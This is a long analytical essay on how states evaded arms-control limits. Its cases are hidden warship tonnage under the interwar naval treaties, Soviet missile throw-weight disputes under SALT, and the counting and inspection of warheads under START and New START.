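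Raeder's testimony describes a similar choice in Germany. In 1934, before the agreement with Britain, he asked Hitler for permission to enlarge two planned 10,000-ton armoured ships and give each a third gun turret. Hitler approved 18,000 to 19,000 tons but not the third turret, because he did not want to harm the negotiations with London. The ships became *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, and eventually received their third turrets. Raeder was defending himself, but he had little to gain from inventing this detail.

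Gun calibre could be hidden. Japan's last battleships, the *Yamato* class, carried 18.1-inch guns that the navy officially described as 16-inch, and the Americans did not learn their true size until the end of the war. Japan had left the treaties by the time it built the ships, and it took extraordinary precautions to keep them secret. During the treaty years, no navy seems to have thought a larger gun worth that much effort.

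### Weight growth, accounting and lies

Warships tend to gain weight as they are built, and Raeder blamed this for the German excess. When his own lawyer asked whether he disputed the violation on tonnage, he answered "No, in no way". He explained that the navy would have few battleships and wanted them to be very hard to sink, so it added internal bulkheads. His designers had not built a heavy warship for many years and kept sending the shipyards additional orders. He said the extra draught was unwelcome because German river mouths are shallow. The navy had simply reported the original design figures and not the later ones.

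Some of this is plausible, and it fits the figures Germany declared. In November 1935 the German naval attaché in London gave *Scharnhorst*'s waterline length as 226 metres and its beam as 30 metres, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025). The internal memorandum has the same length and beam, but puts the draught at 8.55 metres instead of the 7.50 notified to Britain. Germany had therefore misstated only the dimension that a photograph could not reveal. This could have been deliberate, but an honest navy using out-of-date figures could have made the same error, because added weight pushes a hull deeper without making it longer or wider.

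The rest of the memorandum is much harder to reconcile with Raeder's account. It also covers a larger battleship, known as "H", that Germany had not yet begun to build. Its true weight was to be 56,200 tons. The navy listed three weights that it might declare for the ship instead, each with a false draught to match:

| Version of "H" | Declared tons | Declared draught | True draught |
|---|---|---|---|
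| I | 46,850 | 8.40 m | 9.60 m |
| II | 45,000 | 8.15 m | 9.60 m |
| III | 43,000 | 7.85 m | 9.60 m |

Weight added during construction cannot explain the discrepancy for a ship that had not been built. The first false weight is almost exactly the true weight divided by 1.2, so the excess is 20 per cent, the same as for *Scharnhorst*. Someone had evidently turned the existing discrepancy into a rule for calculating false weights.

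The memorandum also gives a motive. One department argued that Germany should not declare more tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race. At the trial, a British prosecutor asked Raeder why he had not notified London that the ships had turned out heavier. Raeder said he could not remember. When shown the passage about the arms race, he replied that it concerned future ships and that the navy had not wanted to seem to be increasing its offensive power.

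Four months after the memorandum, Britain and Germany raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. This made *Bismarck*'s true weight legal, and Raeder's lawyer argued that it had settled the matter. But Germany kept listing the ship at 35,000 tons, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Cruise of the Bismarck* confirms. Most likely, the excess in the first four battleships came at least partly from design changes, and the navy then deliberately concealed it. The navy planned the deception for "H" in advance.

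*Mogami*'s excess weight also came partly from its original design and partly from later changes. Naval histories usually give its design weight as about 9,500 tons, 1,000 more than Japan declared. Most of the remaining 1,700 tons of excess came from late changes and from strengthening a hull that proved too weak.

The British and American ships suggest how much weight growth to expect from a navy trying to comply. *Nelson* and *Pensacola*, built in the 1920s, were lighter than the limit because their designers had left a generous margin. The battleships of the late 1930s exceeded the limit, but Naval Gazing points out that they entered service after the war had ended the treaties, when there was no longer any reason to save weight. *King George V*'s excess of about 5 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how far a ship might exceed the limit without any intent to cheat. It is less than a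 third of *Littorio*'s, which was the smallest among the Axis ships.

*Lexington*'s extra 3,000 tons came instead from a strained reading of the Washington treaty. The treaty let each power convert two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A separate clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The Americans could not make a satisfactory carrier on 33,000 tons, so they decided that both clauses applied to their two conversions, even though the second was about rebuilding ships that a navy already had. The American navy did not hide this, and for most of the ships' careers it listed them at 33,000 tons with an asterisk.

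Some British battleships, including *Nelson*, had tanks along the sides that the crew could fill with water to absorb the blast of a torpedo. Naval Gazing explains that the navy could argue the water did not count towards standard displacement if the tanks normally stayed empty. According to a reader's comment on the same site, the Americans reclassified half the ammunition space in one class of cruiser as an emergency reserve.

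These practices are circumvention, or at worst disputed interpretation, and they occurred where the treaty's wording was open to argument. But *Bismarck*'s 41,700 tons exceeded 35,000 under any reading of the definition, so Germany could claim the lower figure only by lying. Vague wording therefore explains some of the interwar excess, but not the largest or most secretive cases.

### What foreign navies suspected

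The Admiralty had assumed in 1932 that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but not a large one. This assumption did not hold up well with the German ships. According to the blog kriegsmarinemsw (2015), Britain's chief naval constructor took *Bismarck*'s wide beam and shallow declared draught as signs that the ship was meant for the Baltic. If that is right, the false figure misled the British about the ship's purpose as well as its weight.

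The declared draught and tonnage did not match. On the NavWeaps figures, a hull like *Bismarck*'s drawing the declared 7.90 metres would have weighed about 37,000 tons, not 35,000. Only someone who knew the shape of the hull could have worked that out.

Some members of British naval intelligence did suspect by early 1937 that the Germans were lying, according to the same blog. *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (Maiolo, 1996) traces how the Admiralty's technical experts assessed the German navy in these years, and its title reflects the view of at least one of them. *Mogami* had raised suspicion earlier because it seemed to carry too many guns at too high a speed for 8,500 tons. A British constructor reportedly said that the Japanese must be either lying or building their ships out of cardboard, and both explanations turned out to be partly true.

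His reasoning was sound, and his method was probably the best an outsider had. A ship's visible performance puts a lower limit on its hidden weight. The method works best when the excess is large. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by giving false draughts, and that a larger one would become increasingly obvious. Most of the ships in the table fall below that figure.

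Governments that suspected cheating seldom complained. Navy General Board explains that accusing another government of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, which required solid evidence that nobody had. This explanation is convincing for *Bismarck* but less so for *Gorizia*, which the British had examined in their own dry dock. They may have thought an excess of 1,700 tons too small to quarrel over, or not wanted to antagonise Italy in the summer of 1936.

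When the other powers did act on suspicion, they relaxed their own limits. Japanese diplomats implied in 1937 and 1938 that their new battleships might weigh 40,000 tons, and the British and Americans guessed that they would weigh at least 43,000. Although they had no proof, Britain, France and the United States used a clause in the 1936 treaty to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. The *Yamato* class weighed well over 60,000 tons.

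Even seeing *Bismarck* up close was not enough to determine its tonnage under the treaty. A British officer who watched it sink told the *Daily Express* that it looked "nearer 50,000 tons" and was certainly much bigger than the declared 35,000. He was right on both points, since the ship weighed about 50,000 tons when loaded for battle. But the treaty figure excluded fuel, so comparing the two numbers made an excess of 19 per cent look like one of more than 40.

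### What the extra tons were worth

Raeder said that the added weight made the ships harder to sink. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939)* also says that the extra size made *Bismarck* and its sister ship better protected than most foreign battleships, and *Bismarck* did withstand an enormous amount of gunfire. But it sank on its first operation, after an aircraft torpedo jammed its rudders. *Gorizia*'s three sister ships were lost in a single night off Cape Matapan in March 1941. British battleships hit two of them at short range with 15-inch shells, and a cruiser's extra armour gave little protection against shells of that size.

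The hidden weight was also small compared with the fleets. Germany's four battleships together exceeded their declared tonnage by 24,000 tons, less than 5 per cent of the battleship tonnage Britain was allowed. The Admiralty was wrong to think it would easily detect an excess of this size, but closer to the truth in thinking that such an excess would not change the balance of power at sea.

Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that the treaties were valuable because they limited even how much navies cheated. A 12,000-ton cruiser declared as 10,000 tons was a nuisance, but a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns would have been much worse. The limit on gun size probably explains much of this restraint, because a navy could hide a couple of thousand tons in a cruiser's hull but could not easily hide the larger guns that would have made a far bigger cruiser worth building.

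## Missile throw-weight under the SALT agreements

Ballistic missiles raise much the same problem as warships. Outsiders can count them fairly well but can't easily find out how much each one carries. A missile's throw-weight is the weight it can deliver on its trajectory, including the warheads, the stage that aims and releases them, and any decoys. More throw-weight allows larger warheads, or more of them. SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, left out throw-weight in 1972, and SALT II included it in 1979. During each agreement's term, the Soviet Union deployed a missile that the United States considered too heavy.

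### Counting silos

In the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that covered offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. They agreed to check each other by national technical means alone, which suited silos because satellites could photograph them. The freeze held the United States to 1,054 ICBMs and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. It did not limit warheads, and both sides could replace old missiles with better ones.

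Throw-weight was much harder to check than silos, but bargaining also helped keep it out of the agreements. Soviet missiles were generally larger, and the Americans accepted this in return for their own lead in accuracy and in missiles with several warheads. When officials in Washington considered a ceiling on throw-weight for SALT II, they struggled to find an acceptable level. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, thought Moscow would readily accept a ceiling at the Soviet level but that it would be "of doubtful strategic value to the U.S." A ceiling at the American level would have required the Soviet Union to scrap its largest missile, the SS-9, and its replacement.

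The 1972 agreement restricted missile size indirectly, by limiting changes to silos. Neither side could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles. A summary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes this rule as aimed at missiles like the SS-9. The two sides also could not "significantly" enlarge a silo while modernising it, and their delegations took "significantly" to mean by more than 10–15 per cent of the silo's dimensions.

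The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on what made a missile heavy. On the day of signing, the American delegation said it regretted this and would count as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. It added that it expected the Soviet side to give this "due account". The Soviet delegation did not endorse the statement.

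### A larger missile in permitted silos

The largest light ICBM in service was the Soviet SS-11. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing it in some silos with the SS-19, which was much larger and had more than three times the throw-weight.

| Missile | Soviet name | Development began | Throw-weight, kg | Warheads | Accuracy, km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-11 | UR-100K | 1969 | 1,200 | 1 or 3 | 0.96–1.2 |
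| SS-19 | UR-100N | 1970 | 4,350 | 6 | 0.65 |
| SS-13 | RT-2P | 1968 | 600 | 1 | 1.8 |
| SS-25 | Topol | 1977 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.35–0.43 |

The throw-weights in the table are those recorded for the 1991 START treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that both governments accepted these values, which they rounded to the nearest 50 kilograms. The other columns come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry, as reported by Podvig (2008) in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. Accuracy is the distance from the target within which half the warheads should land.

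Part of the extra size came from larger silos. A silo that is 15 per cent wider holds 32 per cent more (1.15² = 1.32), and if it is also 15 per cent deeper it holds 52 per cent more. Soviet designers could also leave less empty space around the missile. The SALT II negotiators settled how to apply the 15 per cent limit by capping any increase in a silo's volume at 32 per cent.

Under the definitions used here, the SS-19 was circumvention rather than a violation. The Soviet Union had kept to the text on launchers, and the American statement bound only the Americans. But the ban on converting light launchers to heavy ones was meant to keep much bigger missiles out of those silos, and the SS-19 defeated much of that purpose. A Soviet diplomat could have called it lawful substitution instead. The Americans signed knowing that the two sides had not agreed on a definition of a "heavy" missile.

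Soviet designers started work on the SS-19 in 1970, two years before the freeze on missile numbers, so the programme did not begin as a way to add throw-weight in place of more missiles. Podvig finds that Soviet leaders approved the SS-19 and two other new missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos. The freeze may have influenced how many they deployed. The Soviet delegation probably refused to define a heavy missile because a definition would have ruled out one that Soviet engineers were already building.

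SALT II defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM in service at signing. The State Department's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), which reproduces the treaty with its agreed interpretations, identifies that missile as the SS-19. A missile that did not fit the earlier American definition of "light" thus became the official upper limit for light missiles. The parties also promised not to circumvent SALT II "in any other manner", which they had not promised in the 1972 agreement.

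### What made a missile new

SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. The Carter administration had first proposed banning new types, but the Soviet Union refused. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later called the restriction "only a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

The rule distinguished new missiles from modernised old ones by comparing them with every ICBM tested before May 1979. A missile counted as new if it differed from all of these in its number of stages or in whether each stage burned solid or liquid fuel, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent.

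Some of these characteristics are much easier to observe than others. Satellites and radars could give a reasonable idea of a missile's length, diameter and number of stages, but its launch-weight and throw-weight had to be calculated.

A further rule covered existing single-warhead missiles that had a device for aiming the warhead. The warhead had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. Without this rule, a government could have built a missile with plenty of unused capacity and added warheads later.

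The negotiators defined throw-weight carefully and said which devices counted towards it, but they did not record the throw-weight of any existing missile. The two sides exchanged data on how many weapons they had, but not on each missile's throw-weight. Each government therefore had to apply the 5 per cent limit to the other's missiles using its own estimate of the older missile's throw-weight.

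### How to weigh a missile in flight

According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), American analysts worked out the characteristics of Soviet missiles by observing test flights and intercepting telemetry, the data that a missile radios to engineers on the ground. A test missile typically sent these data over 40 to 60 channels.

A rocket's acceleration equals its thrust divided by its mass, so anyone who knows the thrust and the acceleration can calculate the mass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile's last stage produces 60,000 newtons of thrust just before it burns out, and an instrument on board measures an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The mass at that moment is 60,000 ÷ 40 = 1,500 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 500 kilograms, the throw-weight is the remaining 1,000 kilograms.

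Radar can track a missile's path and measure its acceleration, but not its thrust or the weight of its empty stage. Telemetry helps determine both, because engineers testing a rocket use it to monitor how the motors perform.

Subtracting the weight of the empty stage magnifies any percentage error in the total. If the analysts overestimate the thrust in this example by 5 per cent, the total is 75 kilograms too high, which is 7.5 per cent of the throw-weight. Their estimate of the empty stage's weight may add further error. The 5 per cent rule compares two missiles, so it combines the errors in two estimates. An outsider would have had great difficulty proving an excess of 6 or 7 per cent, but much less difficulty proving one of 50 per cent.

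### The SS-25

In late 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that the Americans called the SS-24, and declared it as the one new type. A few months later it began testing the SS-25, a smaller missile with one warhead, carried on a truck.

Soviet officials said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a silo-based missile of the 1960s. The SS-25 passed the simplest tests, since both missiles had three stages and burned solid fuel. The official names also fitted the claim, because the SS-13 was the RT-2P and the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM*, was the RT-2PM.

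The United States rejected this explanation. President Reagan's secret directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (December 1985) cited "convincing evidence" from nearly three years of tests, beginning with the missile's throw-weight, and concluded that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50 per cent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference.

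If the SS-25 was an old type of missile, as the Soviet Union could argue, its single warhead had to weigh at least half of its throw-weight. According to Reagan's directive, the warhead weighed less than that, so on the American figures the Soviet Union had broken either this rule or the limit on new types.

Moscow disputed the figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* reports that a Foreign Ministry official said in October 1985 that no deployment had breached the treaty. In June 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, said the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25.

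His argument had some merit. If the SS-13's true throw-weight was 20 per cent above its American estimate and the SS-25's was a sixth below its own, the ratio between them would fall from 1.5 to about 1.04, which is within the limit. The SS-13 estimate was also probably the weaker of the two. Miller (1985) reports in *SALT Shakers* that the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported the treaty, believed American intelligence had less solid information on the SS-13 than on newer and more important missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed only about 60 SS-13s. Miller concluded that the treaty was clear but the evidence was not.

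American analysts did make large errors about other hidden qualities of Soviet missiles. They estimated the accuracy of the modernised missiles of the late 1970s at 220–280 metres, but Soviet tests, according to Podvig, showed about 400 metres. They also overestimated, by several times, the pressure that Soviet silos could withstand. Both errors exaggerated Soviet strength, as Akhromeyev said the throw-weight estimates did.

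The START figures largely settle the dispute in the Americans' favour. In 1991 the Soviet government accepted throw-weights of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, which makes the SS-25's 67 per cent greater. Even with the largest possible rounding errors in both figures, the difference would be 56 per cent (975 ÷ 625). START's definition of throw-weight was not identical to SALT II's, and it used the greatest value shown in any flight test, but neither point could plausibly reduce the difference to 5 per cent. Moscow also had no reason to exaggerate the SS-25's throw-weight, because START capped each side's total. The American estimate of 50 per cent seems, if anything, to have been a little low.

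### The encryption charge

Soviet engineers had been encoding some of their telemetry since the mid-1970s. Washington badly wanted to limit this but did not want to reveal how much it could intercept. American negotiators were trying to restrict "deliberate concealment measures", but for several years they were forbidden to say the word "telemetry", and a Soviet negotiator eventually raised the subject.

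The SALT II compromise let each side encode its telemetry except when this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the treaty". Miller called the treaty "maddeningly vague" on this point. A more specific rule would have had to identify which channels mattered, revealing to each side what the other could read. The same transparency–security trade-off therefore arose even though no inspector ever entered the country.

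Soviet encoding increased sharply around 1981. American officials said it was most extensive in tests of the SS-25. Reagan's directives described the encoding as deliberate obstruction, and Soviet officials replied that they were complying with the rule.

The charge is hard to assess because encryption is weak evidence that Moscow was hiding this particular excess. A government that knows its missile is too heavy has an obvious reason to encode the data that would prove it. But in an earlier directive of the same title, from February 1985, the White House complained of encoding on "new ballistic missiles" generally, not only on the SS-25. Earle guessed that the Soviet Union encoded more once Washington made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The encryption probably shows that Moscow valued secrecy more than American confidence in the treaty.

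### What the SS-25 says about concentration

The best evidence that violations concentrate on limits that are hard to verify is how the Soviet Union used its one permitted new type of ICBM. It had two new missiles, the SS-24 and the SS-25. It declared the SS-24 as the new type and tried to pass off the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13. The SS-24 could not have passed as a modernised older missile, because it burned solid fuel and carried ten warheads, while every older Soviet ICBM with independently aimed warheads burned liquid fuel. The SS-25 resembled the SS-13 in the ways that were easy to see and differed from it in throw-weight, which was hard to measure. However, the SS-24 also flew first, which may be why Moscow declared it.

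The choice resembles Japan's with *Mogami*, when it hid the ship's extra weight but kept the guns within the rules. But Japan lied in the hope that foreigners would accept its ship as legal, whereas the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 openly while Washington was publicly accusing it of cheating. With an excess of 50 per cent or more, the Soviet Union could hardly have expected to escape notice. It needed only to make the charge hard to prove, and it could do that without concealing much about the new missile, because the limit was relative to the old missile and uncertainty about that one was almost as useful.

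The two sides disagreed about the SS-25's numbers, not about what the treaty's words meant, so vague wording does not explain the dispute well. The 5 per cent rule was among the most exact in the treaty, but it lacked an agreed starting figure for the SS-13, which would have removed half of the uncertainty. In the encryption dispute, by contrast, both sides agreed that encoding had increased but argued about whether the treaty allowed it.

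The case also does not show that states cheat wherever they gain most, at least if the gain is supposed to come from throw-weight. The Soviet Union wanted a modern mobile missile, and the extra throw-weight came with it. In Podvig's tables, the warheads on the SS-13 and the SS-25 have the same explosive power, but the SS-25 was four to five times as accurate, and its mobility made it much harder to destroy. Podvig finds that Soviet planners gave mobile missiles high priority for this reason, and Podvig (2021) has translated a note from the Kataev papers that argues for keeping them. SALT II did not limit accuracy, and a protocol had banned mobile ICBMs only for the treaty's first few years.

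Work on the SS-25 began in 1977, two years before the Soviet Union signed SALT II. As with the SS-19, Soviet negotiators agreed to a text while a missile that would strain it was already in development. Because development came before the agreement in both cases, the two missiles are poor evidence that violators shift their cheating to limits that can't be verified.

Mobile missiles were also harder to count. On 1 June 1986 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that the Soviet Union had deployed 72 mobile SS-25s, "each one a violation". The Kataev papers list 99 for both 1985 and 1986. The two sources may have counted at different stages of deployment, but Podvig says that the Americans knew the numbers of silo-based missiles well.

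Calling the SS-25 a violation needs some qualification, because the US Senate never ratified SALT II, which would have expired at the end of 1985 in any case. Reagan's directives treat the limit on new types as a "political commitment" rather than a legal duty, since each side had said it would respect the treaty as long as the other did. A government risks a smaller penalty for breaking such a commitment than for breaking a treaty in force, which would encourage cheating on every limit, not only those that are hard to verify. The same directive of December 1985 also accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit on delivery vehicles, which was much easier to check.

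The United States had its own motives for accusing the Soviet Union. Reagan had described the treaty as seriously flawed, and in 1986 he cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would exceed its limits. The United States was also beginning to develop a second new missile, Midgetman, which would have broken the same rule once testing began. Miller points out that the two governments had settled an earlier suspicion quietly. In the mid-1970s the United States suspected the Soviet Union of building illegal new silos, and the Soviet Union provided information showing that the structures did not hold missiles. By 1985 the Soviet Union would not discuss complaints about SALT II because the United States would not ratify it. This history explains why the dispute was so public and bitter, but the START figures show that the accusation about weight was correct.

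Disputes about throw-weight may have been more common than the public charges suggest, because accusing a rival over a hidden quantity can reveal how the accuser measured it. The February 1985 directive lists the throw-weight of a Soviet submarine-launched missile among the suspected violations but leaves the finding to a separate annex. By December the administration had raised every issue with Moscow except two that it considered too sensitive.

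The military effect of the SS-25's excess was small. By 1990 the Soviet Union had 288 of the missiles, and an extra 400 kilograms on each comes to about 115 tonnes. That was less than 2 per cent of total Soviet missile throw-weight that year, which was 6,626 tonnes according to the Federation of American Scientists. The SS-19 broke no rule, but the 360 deployed at its peak could together deliver about 1,130 tonnes more than the same number of SS-11s, almost ten times the excess on the SS-25s.

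## Counting warheads that nobody can see

A missile's throw-weight limits how many warheads it can carry, but its owner may load fewer. One missile may carry a single warhead while an identical missile in the next silo carries three. The warheads sit on a platform at the top of the missile, under a nose cone, and the missile stands in a closed silo, a launch canister or a submarine's tube. A satellite can photograph the silo lid and the vehicles that drive up to it, but not what the crew lowers inside. Warheads give off radiation, but far too little to detect from orbit.

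Flight tests reveal more, because the nose cone comes off, the warheads separate in space, and radars can count the objects as they fall. An outsider can therefore learn how many warheads a type of missile can release, but not how many any particular missile carries. Negotiators tried several ways to deal with this problem between 1979 and 2010.

### From launchers to warheads

SALT II limited launchers instead of warheads. It set a lower ceiling for missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which carry several warheads that can each strike a separate target. Under the text reprinted by the American Presidency Project, each side could have 820 launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs. Once a government had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The SS-19 had flown both with one warhead and with several, so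 every SS-19 counted as MIRVed. The two sides also agreed to count as MIRVed every ICBM launcher around the towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where some single-warhead missiles stood in silos that looked much like those of the SS-19.

SALT II also limited each existing type of ICBM to the highest number of warheads tested on it by 1 May 1979, and each new type to ten. An outsider could therefore work out that the 820 launchers held at most 8,200 warheads (820 × 10) without seeing inside any of them.

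START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads directly, to 6,000 on each side, but again nobody had to count them one by one. The negotiators attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, such as three for the American Minuteman III, eight for the submarine-launched Trident II and ten for the Soviet SS-18. Each side multiplied these numbers by how many missiles of each type it had. A missile with fewer warheads still counted as carrying the full number unless its owner formally declared a lower one, which the treaty allowed only within limits. Loading more than the attributed number was a violation.

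The rules counted fewer warheads on bombers than they could carry, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The first 150 American bombers with such missiles counted as ten warheads each, although each could carry up to twenty.

In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but they did not agree on what to count. The United States counted warheads on deployed missiles and at bomber bases. The treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which expired in 2009.

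New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile but still counted each bomber as one warhead. Its text, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and let each government decide how to distribute them.

An invented force shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the owner has not declared lower numbers for any of its missiles.

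| Weapons | Warheads loaded or available | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Minuteman IIIs with 1 warhead each | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 Trident IIs with 4 warheads each | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 20 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each | 400 | 200 | 20 |
| 20 bombers with 16 bombs each | 320 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,220 | 1,320 | 540 |

START I overcounts missile warheads by 600 and undercounts bomber weapons by 500, so the errors nearly cancel and its total is only 100 too high. New START counts the missile warheads correctly but misses nearly all the bomber weapons.

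If the owner now adds two warheads to every Minuteman III, the START I total does not change, because the treaty already counts three warheads on each missile. Under New START the total rises by 200, and the other side relies on the owner to report the increase. Attribution under START I left much less to hide, since a violator had to exceed the highest number the treaty allowed for that type. New START gave governments credit for taking warheads off missiles, which is cheaper than scrapping the missiles, but it made the total depend on the exact number on each missile.

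### Looking under the nose cone

New START therefore needed inspectors. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how they counted warheads. When inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors chose one missile, the hosts exposed its front section, and the inspectors counted the warheads. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year.

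Ten missiles is a small sample, but the hosts had to declare a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. If a country declares false numbers for 2 per cent of its missiles, ten random checks have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). At 10 per cent, the chance is 65 per cent. If the 2 per cent deception continued for five years, the chance of finding it would rise to about 64 per cent. These figures assume that the hosts cannot predict the choice and that the inspectors can count what they see.

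The second assumption caused trouble under START I. Warhead shapes are secret, so the treaty let the hosts cover the warheads before inspectors approached. American inspectors complained that the covers on some Russian missiles, and the way crews fitted them, made it hard to be sure how many warheads were underneath. The State Department repeated the complaint in its 2005 compliance report, but the complaint did not amount to a finding that Russia had loaded extra warheads.

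A cover that hides a warhead's design can also hide a second warhead, and a government that complies has as much reason to use covers as one that cheats. New START therefore required a separate cover for each object. If the hosts said an object was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Like the factory-gate sensor of the 1987 treaty, these rules gave inspectors the number they needed while revealing little else.

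Attribution also caused a dispute in the 2000s, when Russia was developing a new missile with several warheads while START I was still in force. Podvig and Woolf count this among the cases that the two governments resolved.

### When the inspections stopped

American officials were satisfied with Russian compliance on strategic arms for a long time. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020), writing as an assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had consistently complied with START, the Moscow Treaty and New START. The same paper accuses Russia of breaking several other agreements, so this finding is unlikely to reflect leniency toward Moscow. Baker likewise finds no known major failure in the verification of START and New START.

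The two governments halted inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. Satellites could still count launchers and bombers.

This is about as close to a natural experiment as nuclear arms control offers. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, judged that the United States and Russia could probably still check the limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Checking the limit of 1,550 warheads would be harder. If violators shift their cheating to limits that become harder to check, Russian warheads should have risen above their limit while launchers stayed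 within theirs.

For the first two and a half years, Russia still declared its totals, although no inspector could check them. Defense Daily's *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year* reports that Russia declared an increase in deployed warheads in early 2021. By September 2022 the declared total was 1,549, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. These declarations count slightly in Russia's favour, because a government that planned to deceive would more likely have reported a comfortably low figure.

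The State Department first accused Russia of violating New START in January 2023, for refusing inspections. It expressed only a concern about warheads, because it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 throughout 2022. It thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department said any excess in earlier months was not militarily significant.

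The U.S. Department of State's reports after the suspension continued to find no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But in its report on 2024, the department added that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for long periods and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. It called this a "serious compliance concern", though it judged that Russia's non-compliance did not threaten American national security.

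The department could not give Russian totals for launchers either, because Russia no longer reported them, but in its compliance findings it raised no comparable suspicion about the 700 and 800 limits. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits but refused to discuss the American concern.

### How strong the evidence is

The public finding is weak evidence that Russia exceeded the warhead limit. The department attributed its doubt to Russia's closeness to the limit in its last declaration and to the lack of information since then. Both would have been true even if Russia had complied. An analyst who can estimate a force of 1,549 warheads only to within 2 per cent may be wrong by about 31 in either direction, and would have to report much the same doubt about a compliant Russia. The classified annex may contain stronger evidence. The Federation of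 American Scientists says that the assessment came from national technical means, which suggests that American analysts had some indication of warhead numbers without inspections, but doesn't show how reliable it was.

A brief excess could also have come from ordinary missile movements. A submarine carrying sixteen missiles with four warheads each would add 64 warheads back to the count when it returned from a long overhaul. If the navy loaded it a few weeks before other missiles left service, Russia would be over the limit for those weeks. This would still be a violation, but closer to a lapse in timing than to a plan for military advantage.

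The contrast between warheads and launchers is also weaker evidence than it seems. In September 2022 Russia declared only 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 160 below the limit of 700. It could have added launchers without breaking that limit, so its compliance reveals little about how much it feared detection by satellite. Italy's 15-inch battleship guns were poor evidence for the same reason. Russia was close only to the warhead limit, which was also the harder of the two to check.

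The department's finding that there was no large-scale excess is much stronger, and the department stated it with high confidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia could eventually add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Loading that many would be hard to hide completely, because crews would have to visit many silos and submarines would have to return to port. A "small number" would be a small fraction of what Russia could have loaded. Losing the inspectors may therefore have led to a little cheating on warheads, but not a lot.

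Some critics believe there was much more. Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, notes that Russian commanders spoke of about 400 ICBMs on duty, roughly 100 more than Russia's declared force allowed. He also cites a Russian general's 2019 remark that strategic warheads had fallen by two-thirds since the Cold War. Starting from a peak of about 10,000, he calculates that Russia still had some 3,300, more than twice the New START limit.

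Neither argument is convincing. The 3,300 warheads would exceed the limit only if nearly all of them counted as deployed, and the general's remark could easily have included warheads in storage or bomber weapons that New START hardly counted. A hundred extra ICBMs would be stronger evidence, but satellites are best at finding that kind of excess. Schneider acknowledges that the State Department's compliance reports appear never to have addressed either point.

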